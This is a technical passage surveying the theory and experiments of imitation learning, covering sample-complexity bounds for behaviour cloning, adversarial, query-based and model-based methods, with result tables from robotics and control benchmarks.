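If TV-AIL picks at random among policies that match equally well, its gap on the worst of these tasks is of order $H\sqrt{|S|/N}$, or $H$ when there are fewer demonstrations than states. Cloning does better here than its general bound suggests, because it errs only when a run starts in a state missing from the demonstrations. Such a run loses at most $H$, so cloning's gap is at most of order $|S|H/N$, which is smaller than TV-AIL's once $N$ exceeds $|S|$.

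*On Generalization of Adversarial Imitation Learning and Beyond* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2021), an earlier version of the work, concluded that plain adversarial imitation provably needs more demonstrations than cloning on some tasks, because matching frequencies is a weak principle. Not every method that uses known dynamics has this weakness. Li, Zhou and Zhang (2025) note in *Near-Optimal Second-Order Guarantees for Model-Based Adversarial Imitation Learning* that the lower bound covers only TV-AIL. MIMIC-MD avoids the mistake in the example by ruling out any policy that departs from a recorded action. Rajaraman and colleagues had conjectured in 2020 that plain matching would fall short of MIMIC-MD's rate for this reason.

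Xu and colleagues acknowledge that closed rooms are rare in practice. Tasks in which some mistakes have no visible consequences are more common, and later steps don't help a frequency-matching learner correct those mistakes.

### The bounds in numbers

The table gives the bounds for a task with 20 states and 10 steps, leaving out constants and capping each value at 10, the largest possible gap.

| Demonstrations | BC, any task | TV-AIL, any task | MIMIC-MD, any task | TV-AIL, tasks with inescapable bad states |
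|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 1 |
| 200 | 10 | 3.2 | 3.2 | 0.32 |
| 2,000 | 1 | 1 | 0.32 | 0.1 |
| 20,000 | 0.1 | 0.32 | 0.032 | 0.032 |
| 200,000 | 0.01 | 0.1 | 0.0032 | 0.01 |

Over all tasks, cloning's bound falls below TV-AIL's once $N$ exceeds $|S|H^2$, which is 2,000 demonstrations here. On tasks with inescapable bad states, this happens only once $N$ exceeds $|S|H^4$, or 200,000, by which point both gaps are negligible. A small change to TV-AIL lowers its gap on those tasks to order $|S|/N$, so cloning's bound no longer falls below it.

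The values in the table are bounds rather than measured performance. The constants could shift every crossing, so 2,000 demonstrations is not a reliable point at which to switch methods. A value of 10 means only that the theory gives no guarantee. Cloning's bound also gives no guarantee from one demonstration in the earlier example of 100 states in a row, even though one is enough there.

The last three columns also assume that the learner knows the dynamics or has made enough rollouts to estimate them well. Those rollouts can require more data than the demonstrations. Li, Zhou and Zhang list guarantees for MB-TAIL, a 2023 method that estimates the dynamics from its own rollouts. For the same task with two actions and a permitted gap of 1, a tenth of the maximum return, MB-TAIL needs about 630 demonstrations and 800,000 rollouts, again without constants. Cloning needs 2,000 demonstrations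 and no rollouts. By these bounds, MB-TAIL takes 8 million environment steps to save about 1,400 demonstrations, or nearly 6,000 steps per demonstration saved.

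## What trial runs and expert queries add for large policy classes, 2024 to 2026

The finite-state bounds assumed that what a learner finds out in one state or at one step doesn't carry over to another. A neural network, by contrast, uses one set of weights to choose the action in every state and at every step. Foster and colleagues proved that, for policies of this kind, the number of demonstrations behaviour cloning needs to reach a given imitation gap grows only linearly with the horizon. Their result assumes that the expert is deterministic, the policy shares its parameters across steps, training minimises the log loss, and the learner's policy class contains the expert's policy. Much of the later work concerns what happens when the last condition, called realizability, fails.

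### Counting spoiled runs instead of wrong steps

The classical bound multiplies the per-step error rate by $H^2$, because an error can occur at any of the $H$ steps and can reduce the total reward by up to $H$.

Foster and colleagues work with whole runs instead. Let $p$ be the probability that learner and expert would disagree at least once in a run. For deterministic policies that reproduce every recorded action, the bound then takes three steps:

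1. The learner loses at most $Hp$. It earns as much as the expert in runs without a disagreement, and it can lose at most $H$ in the others.
2. The value of $p$ is the same whether the expert or the learner controls the run, because a run in which they never disagree is equally likely either way. Measuring $p$ on the expert's runs therefore already accounts for the states that the learner will reach.
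3. A candidate policy that disagrees with the expert in a fraction $p$ of runs matches all $N$ demonstrations with probability $(1-p)^N$, which is at most $e^{-pN}$. With $|\Pi|$ candidates, the chance that any policy with $p$ above $\log(|\Pi|/\delta)/N$ passes this test is at most $\delta$.

Together these give, with probability at least $1-\delta$,

$$J(\pi_E)-J(\hat\pi)\;\le\;H\,\frac{\log(|\Pi|/\delta)}{N}.$$

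The theorem for the log loss has the same form, with an extra factor of 8 and a 2 inside the logarithm. It also allows the learner's policy to be random. With a million candidate policies and 95% confidence, about 1,400 demonstrations are enough to keep the gap below a tenth of the maximum return, whether a run lasts 10 steps or 10,000.

A loss that counts disagreements gives the same rate only if training leaves no errors on the demonstrations. If training leaves an average error of $\varepsilon$ per step, the gap can again reach $H^2\varepsilon$. With the log loss, an excess loss of $\varepsilon$ per demonstration adds only about $H\varepsilon$ to the gap. The difference is partly due to units, since the excess log loss is summed over all $H$ steps while the disagreement error is averaged per step.

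The new bound is compatible with the quadratic lower bound for finite state spaces, because the lower bound assumes a separate policy for every step. With two candidates at each of 1,000 steps, there are $2^{1000}$ policies, so $\log|\Pi|$ grows in proportion to $H$. In the table, $C$ is $\log|\Pi|$, $C_1$ is the same quantity for the choice at a single step, and $u$ is the effect of a single action on the return, as in DAgger's bound. The table omits constants and smaller logarithmic terms.

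| Expert | Policy | Gap, total reward at most 1 | Gap, reward up to 1 per step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deterministic | Shared across steps | $C/N$ | $HC/N$ |
| Deterministic | Separate for each step | $HC_1/N$ | $H^2C_1/N$ |
| Random, worst case | Shared across steps | $\sqrt{C/N}$ | $H\sqrt{C/N}$ |
| Random, small $u$ | Shared across steps | not given | $u\sqrt{HC/N}+HC/N$ |

If the expert acts at random, the number of demonstrations needed to hold the gap in the third row to a fixed size can again grow as $H^2$, even with shared parameters. DAgger still has an advantage when each step has its own policy, because its bound replaces one factor of $H$ in the second row with $u$. That advantage disappears with shared parameters.

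Foster and colleagues tested the prediction on MuJoCo's Walker2d and the Atari game BeamRider, with runs of 50 to 500 steps. The learner's network had the same architecture as the expert's. They scaled the rewards so that the expert's return was about 1 at every horizon $H$. Under this scaling, the theory predicts that the gap does not depend on $H$. As runs got longer, the gap stayed roughly flat on Walker2d and shrank slightly on BeamRider, perhaps because a longer demonstration contains more state-action pairs.

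The gap grew with the horizon in two other tasks, slightly in a game of steering between obstacles and more clearly when a small transformer had to close a sequence of brackets in the right order. In the bracket task, the expert becomes more complicated as sequences get longer, so the learner needs a larger class of policies. This fits the theory, but it also means a longer horizon can still make a task harder to learn.

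On Walker2d, training with log loss gave about the same returns as training with squared error. Log loss was more useful for choosing between policies when the reward is unknown. In a training run with 500 demonstrations, log loss on held-out demonstrations tracked the return closely, whereas some policies with nearly the same held-out squared error had very different returns.

### A lower bound that extra access does not remove

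Without further assumptions, no amount of expert help during training improves on the linear growth. Foster and colleagues prove this with two states, one common and one rare. Each run starts in the rare state with probability about $1/N$ and otherwise in the common one, and it stays in its starting state whatever the agent does. The two possible experts take the same action in the common state and different actions in the rare one, where only the true expert's action earns a reward of 1 per step.

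In about 37% of cases, none of $N$ runs starts in the rare state, and the learner has to guess. A wrong guess adds $H$ to the loss in the one run in $N$ that starts there, so the expected loss is about $0.37\times0.5\times H/N$, or $0.18H/N$. The learner in this analysis may act in the environment and see the expert's choice at every step, but this doesn't help because it cannot choose where a run starts. The task is also as forgiving as possible, since a single wrong action adds only 1 to the loss.

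Adversarial methods use $N$ demonstrations and any number of unlabelled rollouts, but cannot query the expert. Foster and colleagues leave these methods out of the comparison, but believe they can need fewer demonstrations than offline methods on some tasks. The theorem as stated does not cover them, because it counts $N$ runs in total, while GAIL may use 25,000 rollouts alongside four demonstrations.

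However, the proof still applies. Both possible experts act in the same environment, so unlabelled rollouts look the same whichever expert made the demonstrations. The learner could find out from them that the rare state exists and that neither button leads out of it, but not which button the expert would press there. No adversarial method can therefore guarantee a gap below order $H/N$ on every task.

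This worst case depends on actions having no consequences. In the tasks with inescapable bad states, rollouts can help because later states reveal a wrong action. Queries can also help on particular tasks. Foster and colleagues added a state to their example that the expert never visits, but where its answer to a query would reveal which expert it is. A learner that deliberately visits that state and queries the expert needs a number of runs that does not grow with $H$. Cloning and DAgger are not designed to seek out that state, so they still lose an amount of order $H/N$.

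### Continuous actions and exponential errors

The counting argument requires the learner to choose exactly the expert's action most of the time, which is reasonable for video game buttons but not for steering angles. *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie, 2025) gives an example. A learner sees the exact values of a function with limited slope at $N$ random points between 0 and 1. It can predict the function elsewhere to within about $1/N$, but in the worst case its predictions are almost never exactly right. Learner and expert then disagree in every run, so $p$ is 1 and Foster and colleagues' bound gives no guarantee.

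With continuous actions, the loss depends on what the environment does with small errors. Simchowitz and colleagues proved that these errors can grow exponentially even in environments that look safe. In their tasks the expert is smooth and deterministic. Disturbances die out exponentially fast, both under the expert's control and with no control at all. They considered every method that learns only from demonstrations and returns a smooth policy, either deterministic or with the same noise in every state. For each such method, some task in the family produces a loss of at least order

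$$1.05^H\,\epsilon_N ,$$

up to a fixed ceiling, where $\epsilon_N$ is the error that a good method can achieve in the expert's own states. The factor $1.05^H$ is about 130 for runs of 100 steps and 17,000 for runs of 200. Because $\epsilon_N$ shrinks only as a power of $N$, the number of demonstrations needed to hold the loss down grows exponentially with the horizon. The result covers cloning, offline RL and inverse RL without rollouts, and knowing the reward does not help.

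A one-dimensional example shows how this can happen. Suppose the next state is either $0.5x+u$ or $0.5x-u$, where $x$ is the state and $u$ the action, and the learner does not know which. With no action, both systems halve $x$ at every step. The expert chooses $u=-0.9x$ in the first system and $u=0.9x$ in the second, which multiplies $x$ by $-0.4$ at every step and brings it to 0 faster. In the wrong system, either policy multiplies $x$ by 1.4, so an error of 0.001 grows to about 0.8 in 20 steps. Demonstrations that all stay at $x=0$ fit both systems equally well.

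In this simplified version, the learner could stay safe by doing nothing. Simchowitz and colleagues' construction rules this out by using more dimensions, so that doing nothing would contradict the recorded actions. It also relies on the restrictions on the learner's policy, and fails if the policy is allowed to change abruptly, remember earlier steps or vary its noise from state to state.

Current robotics methods often use such policies. In a simulation of one of the hard tasks, a policy cloned with squared error drifted far from the expert. Diffusion policies, which generate actions by gradually removing noise from random numbers, drifted less. Executing the predicted actions in blocks of four or eight reduced the drift further. Sending no control signal still did better in the long run than any learned policy.

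If the environment may be unstable without control, there are tasks on which every offline method fails, whatever kind of policy it returns. Even in such environments, plain cloning avoids exponential growth in error when the demonstrations cover varied enough states and the expert's control is stable.

Foster and colleagues' Walker2d test also used continuous actions, so a cloned policy would practically never match the expert's actions exactly. The flat gap in that test is therefore better evidence that this walker tolerates small errors than that the theorem explains the cloned policy's success.

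The exponential lower bound also depends on the learner not knowing the dynamics. A learner that knew them could consider only policies that keep the system stable and so avoid the exponential growth, though the search might take a lot of computation. In the one-dimensional example, the learner could tell which system it is in from a single rollout with a small push, without querying the expert.

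### OVI and learners too small to copy the expert

Realizability can also fail because the learner's network is smaller than the expert's, as when engineers compress a large model into a small one. In *When Does On-Policy Interaction Help?* (July 2026), Viano, Moulin and colleagues asked whether such a learner could succeed with something simpler than the expert's policy. They used the expert's value function $Q^E(s,a)$, the expected total reward from taking action $a$ in state $s$ and following the expert afterwards.

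Suppose two buttons are equally good in each of 1,000 states, and the expert has settled on one in each state with no pattern. To copy the expert, a learner must store 1,000 arbitrary choices, while the value function only has to give both buttons the same value.

Viano and colleagues' method, OVI (on-policy value-based imitation learning), starts from an exact formula for the imitation gap:

$$J(\pi_E)-J(\pi)=\sum_{h=1}^{H}\mathbb{E}_{s_h\sim\pi}\big[Q_h^E(s_h,\pi_E)-Q_h^E(s_h,\pi)\big],$$

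where $Q(s,\pi)$ is the average of $Q$ over the actions that $\pi$ takes in $s$. The states come from the learner's own runs. The learner does not know $Q^E$, but suppose its class of value functions $\mathcal Q$ contains it. A policy that falls little behind the expert under every function in $\mathcal Q$ then also falls little behind under $Q^E$.

OVI finds such a policy one time step at a time, like Ross and Bagnell's forward training. For step $h$, it works as follows:

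1. Run the policies already learned for the earlier steps, and ask the expert for its action in the state reached. Repeat this to collect a set of labelled states.
2. Start with a policy that chooses every action equally often.
3. Find the function in $\mathcal Q$ under which the expert's actions beat the policy's by the widest average margin.
4. Multiply the probability of each action by $e^{\eta Q(s,a)}$, where $\eta$ is a small step size, and rescale the probabilities to add up to 1.
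5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 many times, and keep the average of the resulting policies.

Steps 3 and 4 set a policy against an opponent, so OVI is adversarial in much the same sense as GAIL. But these steps use a fixed set of labelled states and no further rollouts. This works because OVI learns one step at a time, and the states at step $h$ depend only on the policies for earlier steps, which are already fixed.

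To bring the gap below $\epsilon$ with high probability, OVI needs at most about

$$\frac{H^5\,Q_{\max}^4\,\log A\,\log(|\mathcal Q|/\delta)}{\epsilon^4}$$

expert queries, where $A$ is the number of actions and $Q_{\max}$ is the largest possible total reward. The bound on environment steps is $H$ times larger. The size of the policy class does not appear, but the other terms are large. For runs of 10 steps with rewards of up to 1 per step and a permitted gap of 1, the formula without its logarithms gives a billion queries. A variant called OVI+ reuses the expert's answers and brings this down to about 100,000, while its bound on rollouts stays at about a billion.

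Offline methods cannot exploit a simple value function in this way. Viano and colleagues constructed two-step tasks that have only two candidate value functions, yet every offline method needs a number of demonstrations proportional to the number of states. OVI solves these tasks with one expert query in a state that the expert never visits.

Methods that derive their policy from a value function, such as IQ-Learn, can fail even with unlimited demonstrations. In a task with three states and two steps, their loss stays at 1/4 or more. Two actions have the same value at the start, so a policy based on values has to use both equally often, although the expert uses only one. The other action leads to a state missing from the demonstrations, so the learner has no data on how to act there. A cloned policy that can represent the expert's choice would copy the expert's action and never reach that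 state.

Viano and colleagues tested OVI on four small control tasks while shrinking the learner's network. The expert had two hidden layers of 64 units, and the learners had two hidden layers of 2 to 64 units. Behaviour cloning and SPOIL, an offline method based on value functions, received ten demonstrations. DAgger and OVI queried the expert along their own runs for ten rounds. Each result was an average over 50 random seeds.

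At full width, cloning and DAgger did well on all four tasks, but their returns fell as the networks shrank. OVI did best at every width and still performed well with two units per layer. SPOIL's returns generally fell faster than OVI's, especially on pole balancing and Acrobot.

DAgger also had expert queries and SPOIL also used value functions, so the test supports the claim that queries and value functions work best together. The test used a simplified version of OVI with one policy for all steps, which the theorem does not cover. It also included no method like GAIL, which uses rollouts but no queries, so it cannot show how much of OVI's advantage depended on querying the expert.

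OVI and cloning also learn different things. In another test, OVI reached the expert's return faster than DAgger, but the distribution of its runs came no closer to the expert's. This would matter to a user who wants a car to drive in a particular person's style, though it may not matter to one who cares only about return. The guarantee also depends on the hidden reward, because $Q^E$ does, so a designer without a reward cannot directly check that $\mathcal Q$ contains the right function.

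### A faster rate for a regularised gap

For general function classes, the guarantees of adversarial methods had shrunk slowly, as $1/\sqrt K+1/\sqrt N$ for $K$ rollouts and $N$ demonstrations. Halving the gap therefore took four times as many of each. In September 2026, Zhou, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Provable Benefits of Regularization*, proved a bound of order

$$\frac1K+\frac1N ,$$

for which twice as many of each are enough. It also holds for experts that act at random, but it applies to a regularised imitation gap instead of the ordinary one.

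Dually Regularized AIL adds two penalties to the adversarial objective. One keeps the policy close to a reference policy, which can be a cloned policy or one that chooses every action equally often. The other penalises the square of the learned reward on both the expert's and the learner's state-action pairs, much as LS-IQ does. Before each rollout, the method estimates action values from all earlier transitions under the latest reward. It adds a bonus for state-action pairs whose values are still uncertain, so that the learner explores them.

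The squared penalty helps by reducing the effect of estimation error, as a single state-action pair shows. Let $d$ be the difference between the expert's and the learner's visit frequencies at that pair. Without the penalty, the opponent chooses a reward $r$ between −1 and 1 to maximise $dr$. It estimates $d$ from the demonstrations, with an error $e$ of order $1/\sqrt N$. If the error flips the sign of $d$, the opponent's choice can fall short of the maximum by up to $2|e|$. With the penalty, the opponent maximises $dr-\tfrac{\alpha}{2}r^2$, where $\alpha$ is the strength of the penalty. The best choice is $r=d/\alpha$, and using $d+e$ in place of $d$ lowers the objective by only $e^2/2\alpha$, which is of order $1/N$.

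In the same example, the regularised gap can be much smaller than the gap under an ordinary reward. The largest value of the penalised objective is $d^2/2\alpha$, whereas an ordinary reward of 1 at that pair would produce a gap of $|d|$. With $\alpha=1$ and $d=0.01$, the penalised value is 0.00005 and the ordinary gap is 0.01. Reducing the penalised value to order $1/N$ therefore guarantees only that $|d|$ is of order $1/\sqrt N$, which is the old rate.

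The penalty on the policy adds its own bias, because the best policy under the penalised objective is a compromise between matching the expert and staying near the reference. Weaker penalties reduce both biases but increase the bound, which contains factors of $1/\alpha$ and $1/\tau$, where $\tau$ is the strength of the policy penalty. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that their rates do not directly apply to the ordinary imitation gap. Foster and colleagues had already proved that, for stochastic experts, no method can beat $1/\sqrt N$ for that gap in the worst case.

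### What rollouts buy and what queries buy

Rollouts show the learner where its own actions lead. The recordings lack this information in the continuous-action tasks, where they fit two systems that need opposite corrections. Rollouts also help when a mistake leads to states that the expert never visits. They are useless in the two-state example because both buttons lead to the same place, so more rollouts cannot replace a missing demonstration.

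Expert queries show what the expert would do in states missing from the demonstrations. They help most when the learner cannot copy the expert exactly and will end up in those states, as OVI's small networks do. When the expert is deterministic and the learner can represent its policy with shared parameters, the worst-case bounds show no benefit from queries.

On some tasks, either trial runs or expert queries can supply the missing information. Viano and colleagues considered two-step tasks in which the learner knows the reward exactly but not which first action leads to the rewarding state. It can find out by asking the expert or by trying actions, but the number of runs it needs still grows in proportion to the number of states. Querying the expert in a new state usually requires a trial run too, because the learner has to reach that state first.

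## Learning a model of the environment to save rollouts, 2016 to 2026

Much of what a learner finds out in a rollout concerns the environment and not the expert, such as how a block slides when a gripper pushes it or how far a body can lean before it falls. These facts stay true when the policy changes. A learner can therefore use its rollouts to train a world model, which predicts the next state from the current state and action, and do most of its practice inside that model. In adversarial imitation the usual loop is:

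1. Run the current policy in the environment for a short time and store the transitions.
2. Train the world model on the stored transitions and the demonstrations.
3. Start from stored states and use the model to generate imagined rollouts of the current policy.
4. Train the discriminator to tell the demonstrations from the imagined rollouts, and train the policy on the resulting rewards.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 many times, then go back to step 1.

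Steps 3 and 4 take computing time but require no interaction with the environment. Because the imagined rollouts come from the current policy, the discriminator compares the expert with that policy rather than with the mixture of past policies that DAC uses.

Imagined rollouts add no information about the expert, because even real rollouts do not depend on which expert made the demonstrations. A learner with a perfect model can do no better than one that knows the dynamics, so the lower bound of order $H^{3/2}/N$ for known dynamics still applies.

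### How a policy exploits model errors

Rafailov, Yu and colleagues (2021), in *Visual Adversarial Imitation Learning using Variational Models*, bounded the harm that an inaccurate model can do. Let $\alpha$ be the model's largest error in predicting the next state, measured by total variation distance, and let $\hat p_\pi$ be the learner's visit frequencies inside the model. With rewards between 0 and 1,

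$$J(\pi_E)-J(\pi)\;\le\;\frac{D_{\mathrm{TV}}(\hat p_\pi,\,p_E)}{1-\gamma}+\frac{\alpha}{(1-\gamma)^2}.$$

Training inside the model can shrink only the first term. With $\gamma=0.99$, the largest possible return is 100. An $\alpha$ of 0.001 adds 10 to the bound, and an $\alpha$ of 0.01 adds 100, so the bound then guarantees nothing. The second term grows with the square of the effective horizon, like the classical bound for cloning, but the learner can reduce it by taking more environment steps, without help from the expert.

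Training also tends to push the policy toward plans that the model overrates. Suppose a policy can choose among 100 equally good plans, and the model misjudges the value of each by a random amount with a standard deviation of 1. The plan that looks best will look about 2.5 better than it is. A policy that searches millions of action sequences has many more chances to find an overrated plan. A discriminator trained only on imagined rollouts won't catch these errors, because a run that looks like the expert's inside the model gets a high reward even if the real robot would fall over. Returning to the environment in step 1 exposes the errors and supplies data to correct them.

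### MGAIL and the slope of the discriminator

GAIL uses the discriminator's output only to score actions the learner has already tried. Because the discriminator is a neural network, one can also calculate its gradients, which measure how its output would change if the state or action changed slightly. *Model-based Adversarial Imitation Learning* (Baram, Anschel and Mannor, 2016), the first of these methods, used these gradients and its model of the environment to train the policy directly, a more modest use of a model than generating imagined rollouts.

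To use the slope for the state, the learner has to know how its actions change the state. Baram and colleagues trained a forward model $s'=f(s,a)$ for this purpose. They also wrote the policy's random action as $a=\mu_\theta(s)+\xi\,\sigma_\theta(s)$, where $\xi$ comes from a standard bell curve, so that the action has a slope with respect to the policy's parameters $\theta$. The effect of the action on the discriminator's output at the next state is then a product of three slopes:

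$$\frac{\partial D}{\partial s'}\cdot\frac{\partial f}{\partial a}\cdot\frac{\partial a}{\partial\theta}.$$

If $D$ rises by 0.2 for each unit that the next state moves to the right, and the model predicts half a unit of movement per unit of force, then an extra unit of force raises $D$ by about 0.1. The learner can use this estimate to adjust the policy without first trying the stronger push. Repeating the calculation backwards from the last step of a run to the first accounts for how early actions affect later states.

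*End-to-End Differentiable Adversarial Imitation Learning* (Baram, Anschel and colleagues, 2017) calls its method MGAIL. As *Dyna-AIL* (2019) points out, MGAIL still takes its states from real rollouts, probably because its forward model was not accurate enough to generate them.

With four demonstrations, MGAIL scored 3,670 on Hopper and 6,916 on Walker, while GAIL scored 3,614 and 4,878. With 25 demonstrations, the Walker scores were closer, at 7,070 for MGAIL and 6,832 for GAIL. Baram and colleagues took the GAIL scores from Ho and Ermon, whose demonstrations each held about 50 state-action pairs. They describe their own demonstrations as 1,000 steps long and don't mention subsampling them, so MGAIL may have had twenty times as much expert data. They also write that MGAIL needs relatively few environment steps, but don't say how many.

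### Linear models on a robot arm

In *Sample-efficient Adversarial Imitation Learning from Observation*, Torabi, Geiger and colleagues (2019) taught a physical robot with a much simpler kind of model. The robot, a six-jointed industrial arm called the UR5, learned to reach for a point in space from demonstrations that recorded the arm's states but not its actions.

Their method relies on a result from control theory. If the next state is a linear function of the state and action, and the cost is quadratic, there is a formula for the best controller, called a linear quadratic regulator (LQR). Each round of training has four steps:

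1. Run the current controller five times, for 100 steps or 10 seconds each.
2. Fit a separate linear model of the dynamics at each of the 100 steps.
3. Train a discriminator to tell the expert's successive states from the arm's.
4. Approximate the discriminator's score with a quadratic function and solve for a better controller, limiting how far it can move from the old one.

In simulation, Torabi and colleagues compared this with GAIfO, a version of GAIL for demonstrations without actions, giving both methods five rollouts per round. The linear method soon performed better and peaked at around round 30, after 15,000 environment steps or 25 minutes of movement. It got worse from about round 60, and GAIfO eventually overtook it. They suspect that the discriminator kept improving after the simple controller had reached its limit. On the physical arm, 25 rounds were enough to slightly exceed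 the simulated results.

Reaching suits this method because an arm moving through free space has smooth dynamics. Sudden contact between the gripper and an object would be harder to describe with linear pieces.

### V-MAIL and learning from images

V-MAIL, a method from Rafailov and colleagues, trains a world model, a discriminator and a policy for robots and simulated bodies that have only camera images as input. It compresses the images and actions so far into a short list of numbers, called a latent state. The world model predicts the next latent state, and the discriminator and policy also use latent states, so imagined rollouts do not require generating images. Training the model to reconstruct the images keeps the relevant details in the latent state. If the latent state preserves all the information that past images and actions contain about the true state, then matching the expert's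 latent states is enough to match its true states.

V-MAIL was tested against two model-free methods, DAC and SQIL, both adapted to images, on five tasks with 10 demonstrations each. In a car-racing game, V-MAIL came close to the expert in about 200,000 environment steps, while DAC and SQIL did no worse than behavioral cloning but stayed well below the expert. On a task with a three-fingered robot hand, V-MAIL succeeded in under 100,000 steps, while DAC improved considerably but then regressed, and SQIL made no progress. With a single demonstration, V-MAIL beat the other methods with ten on a walking task and a running task, although it fell short of the expert on one of them. It made little progress on the hardest task, rotating two balls in a simulated hand.

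V-MAIL saved fewer environment steps than one might expect. On the walking and running tasks, DAC and SQIL learned faster at first, but V-MAIL's performance, unlike theirs, did not collapse later. Rafailov and colleagues also tested DAC on V-MAIL's latent states, with no imagined rollouts. This version was more stable than DAC on raw images but about 30% less sample-efficient than V-MAIL, so a good part of the benefit came from compressing the images. They conclude only that V-MAIL matches the sample efficiency of earlier model-free methods.

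The model was more valuable when the task changed. After training on standing and running, V-MAIL learned to walk from 10 new demonstrations and no further environment steps, and reached 93% of the expert's return. Cloning the same demonstrations reached 27%, and reusing the policy from the most similar earlier task reached 21%. The earlier tasks still required environment steps, but a model of a body's movements can be reused to imitate many experts.

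An agent can also learn well from images without a world model. *Adversarial Imitation Learning from Visual Observations using Latent Information* (2023) introduced LAIL, which also uses latent states but trains without imagined rollouts. LAIL scored 873 on swinging up a pole, compared with 512 for V-MAIL and 881 for the expert. On spinning an object with a finger, it scored 775 and V-MAIL scored 476. The two were close on catching a ball in a cup, with 962 for LAIL and 939 for V-MAIL, and plain cloning scored 971. LAIL took 13% to 31% of V-MAIL's computing time to reach three-quarters of the expert's score.

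### Conservative models and where to explore

V-MAIL's policy gets full reward for an imagined run even where the model has little data. Kolev and colleagues added a penalty for such runs in *Efficient Imitation Learning with Conservative World Models* (2024). Their method, CMIL, trains several predictors of the next state. The predictors tend to agree where data is plentiful and disagree elsewhere, so their disagreement $U$ indicates how far to trust the model. The policy's reward becomes $D-\alpha U$, where $\alpha$ sets the size of the penalty.

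*Beyond Conservatism* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) points out that the cautious policy also collects the real data, so the learner rarely visits states where the model is poor, and the model stays poor there. If a gust or a slipping foot later pushes the robot into such a state, the policy has had little useful practice at recovering. Exploring wherever the model is uncertain would be wasteful, though, because most unfamiliar states are irrelevant to the task.

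Their method, RECON, trains a second policy, the explorer, to collect data in states that are unfamiliar but from which the main policy can still recover. It estimates recoverability inside the model:

1. Take the last state of an imagined run by the explorer.
2. Continue from there with the main policy for five imagined steps.
3. Compare the discriminator's score at each of the last three steps with $\delta$, the main policy's recent average.
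4. Convert each difference into a number between 0 and 1 with the S-shaped function $\sigma(x)=1/(1+e^{-x})$, and keep the largest:

$$G=\max_{h}\;\sigma\!\left(\frac{D_h-\delta}{0.05}\right).$$

$G$ is 0.73 when the best score is 0.05 above the average and 0.02 when it is 0.2 below. The main policy's reward is $D-10U$, as in CMIL, and the explorer's is $D+10UG$, so the explorer is rewarded for uncertainty only where recovery looks likely. In a run of 500 steps, the explorer controls 150 steps in short bursts and the main policy controls the rest. After training, only the main policy is used.

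Chen and colleagues compared RECON with cloning, an image version of DAC, V-MAIL and CMIL, giving each method the same demonstrations and the same number of environment steps. RECON did best or about as well as the best method on all eight tasks. The comparison with CMIL is the most informative because the two differ only in how they collect data. The table gives returns for the first two tasks and success rates for the others. In the last two columns, each action took effect one or two steps late.

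| Task | CMIL | RECON | CMIL, delayed | RECON, delayed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper Stand | 906 | 909 | 409 | 596 |
| Walker Run | 421 | 594 | 133 | 185 |
| Drawer Open | 100% | 100% | 95% | 97% |
| Faucet Close | 30% | 70% | 5% | 85% |
| Handle Press | 75% | 70% | 80% | 80% |
| Hammer | 0% | 2.5% | 8% | 26% |
| U-Maze | 40% | 45% | 37% | 44% |
| PointMaze | 41% | 100% | 30% | 100% |

The gains on Walker Run and PointMaze are large and fit the explanation. In PointMaze, CMIL's agent often drifted into the wall at a bend, where it had collected little data on how to recover. Removing $G$ and exploring by uncertainty alone hurt performance most on the same two tasks. The smaller differences mean little with three training runs per method. RECON did better on Faucet Close and Hammer with delayed actions than without, which is hard to explain except as noise.

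Using the model to decide where to collect more data for it is somewhat circular. Chen and colleagues found that predicted recoverability agreed well with actual recoveries in PointMaze, but acknowledge that the estimate is less reliable farther from familiar states.

### Second-order guarantees and nearly deterministic tasks

In October 2025, Li, Zhou and Zhang gave model-based adversarial imitation a guarantee that becomes stronger as a task becomes more predictable. Their algorithm, MB-AIL, makes one rollout per round and then does three things:

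1. It updates the reward so that the expert scores well against all the policies so far.
2. It keeps every candidate model that explains the recorded transitions almost as well as the best one.
3. It picks the policy and model that together promise the highest return under the current reward, which sends the learner to places that might turn out well.

The guarantee is called second-order because it depends on the variance of the total reward in a run. Scale the rewards so that this total is at most 1, and let $\epsilon$ be the permitted imitation gap. Let $\sigma_E^2$ be the variance of the expert's total reward and $\sigma^2$ the largest variance for any policy the algorithm might use, each taken under whichever candidate reward makes it largest. Up to constants and smaller logarithmic terms, the required numbers of demonstrations $N$ and rollouts $K$ are

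$$N\approx\frac{\sigma_E^2\log|\mathcal R|}{\epsilon^2}+\frac{\log|\mathcal R|}{\epsilon},\qquad K\approx\frac{1+\sigma^2 C}{\epsilon^2}+\frac{C}{\epsilon},$$

where $|\mathcal R|$ is the number of candidate rewards and $C$ measures the complexity of the candidate models and rewards. Neither formula contains the horizon.

The variance matters because the learner has to estimate the expert's average total reward from a sample of runs. It needs many runs if the total varies widely, but only one if every run gives the same total. For a gap of 0.01 and $\log|\mathcal R|=10$, the formula gives 26,000 demonstrations when the variance is 0.25, the maximum for a total between 0 and 1, and about 1,010 when the standard deviation is 0.01. In a nearly deterministic task, halving the permitted gap roughly doubles the number of demonstrations needed instead of quadrupling it.

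Lower variance reduces the number of rollouts needed, but only up to a point. Even with no variance, the 1 in the formula for $K$ leaves a term of $1/\epsilon^2$, or 10,000 rollouts in this example. This term comes from the procedure that updates the reward, and it disappears only if we ignore that procedure's error.

The number of demonstrations MB-AIL needs depends on the number of candidate rewards, whereas in Foster and colleagues' bounds for cloning it depends on the number of candidate policies. This favors adversarial imitation when the designer can narrow down the reward. With only one candidate reward, the task becomes ordinary RL and needs no demonstrations. Cloning has the advantage when the expert is deterministic but the environment is random, because the number of demonstrations it needs still grows as $1/\epsilon$, compared with $1/\epsilon^2$ for MB-AIL.

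Li, Zhou and Zhang also proved a lower limit on the number of rollouts and describe MB-AIL as nearly optimal when demonstrations are scarce. The limit's main term contains a factor of $e^{-N}$, where $N$ is the number of demonstrations. This factor is below 0.0001 with ten demonstrations, so the limit is too low to be informative for tasks with more than a few demonstrations unless the permitted gap is tiny.

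They tested a neural-network version with 64 demonstrations against behavioral cloning, GAIL and OPT-AIL, which is a model-free adversarial method with its own guarantees. The last two columns give the approximate number of environment steps needed to reach the best performance.

| Task | Expert | BC | GAIL | OPT-AIL | MB-AIL | Steps, OPT-AIL | Steps, MB-AIL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 3,609 | 2,857 | 3,212 | 3,439 | 3,451 | 210,000 | 60,000 |
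| Walker | 4,637 | 2,697 | 3,777 | 4,238 | 4,170 | 320,000 | 120,000 |
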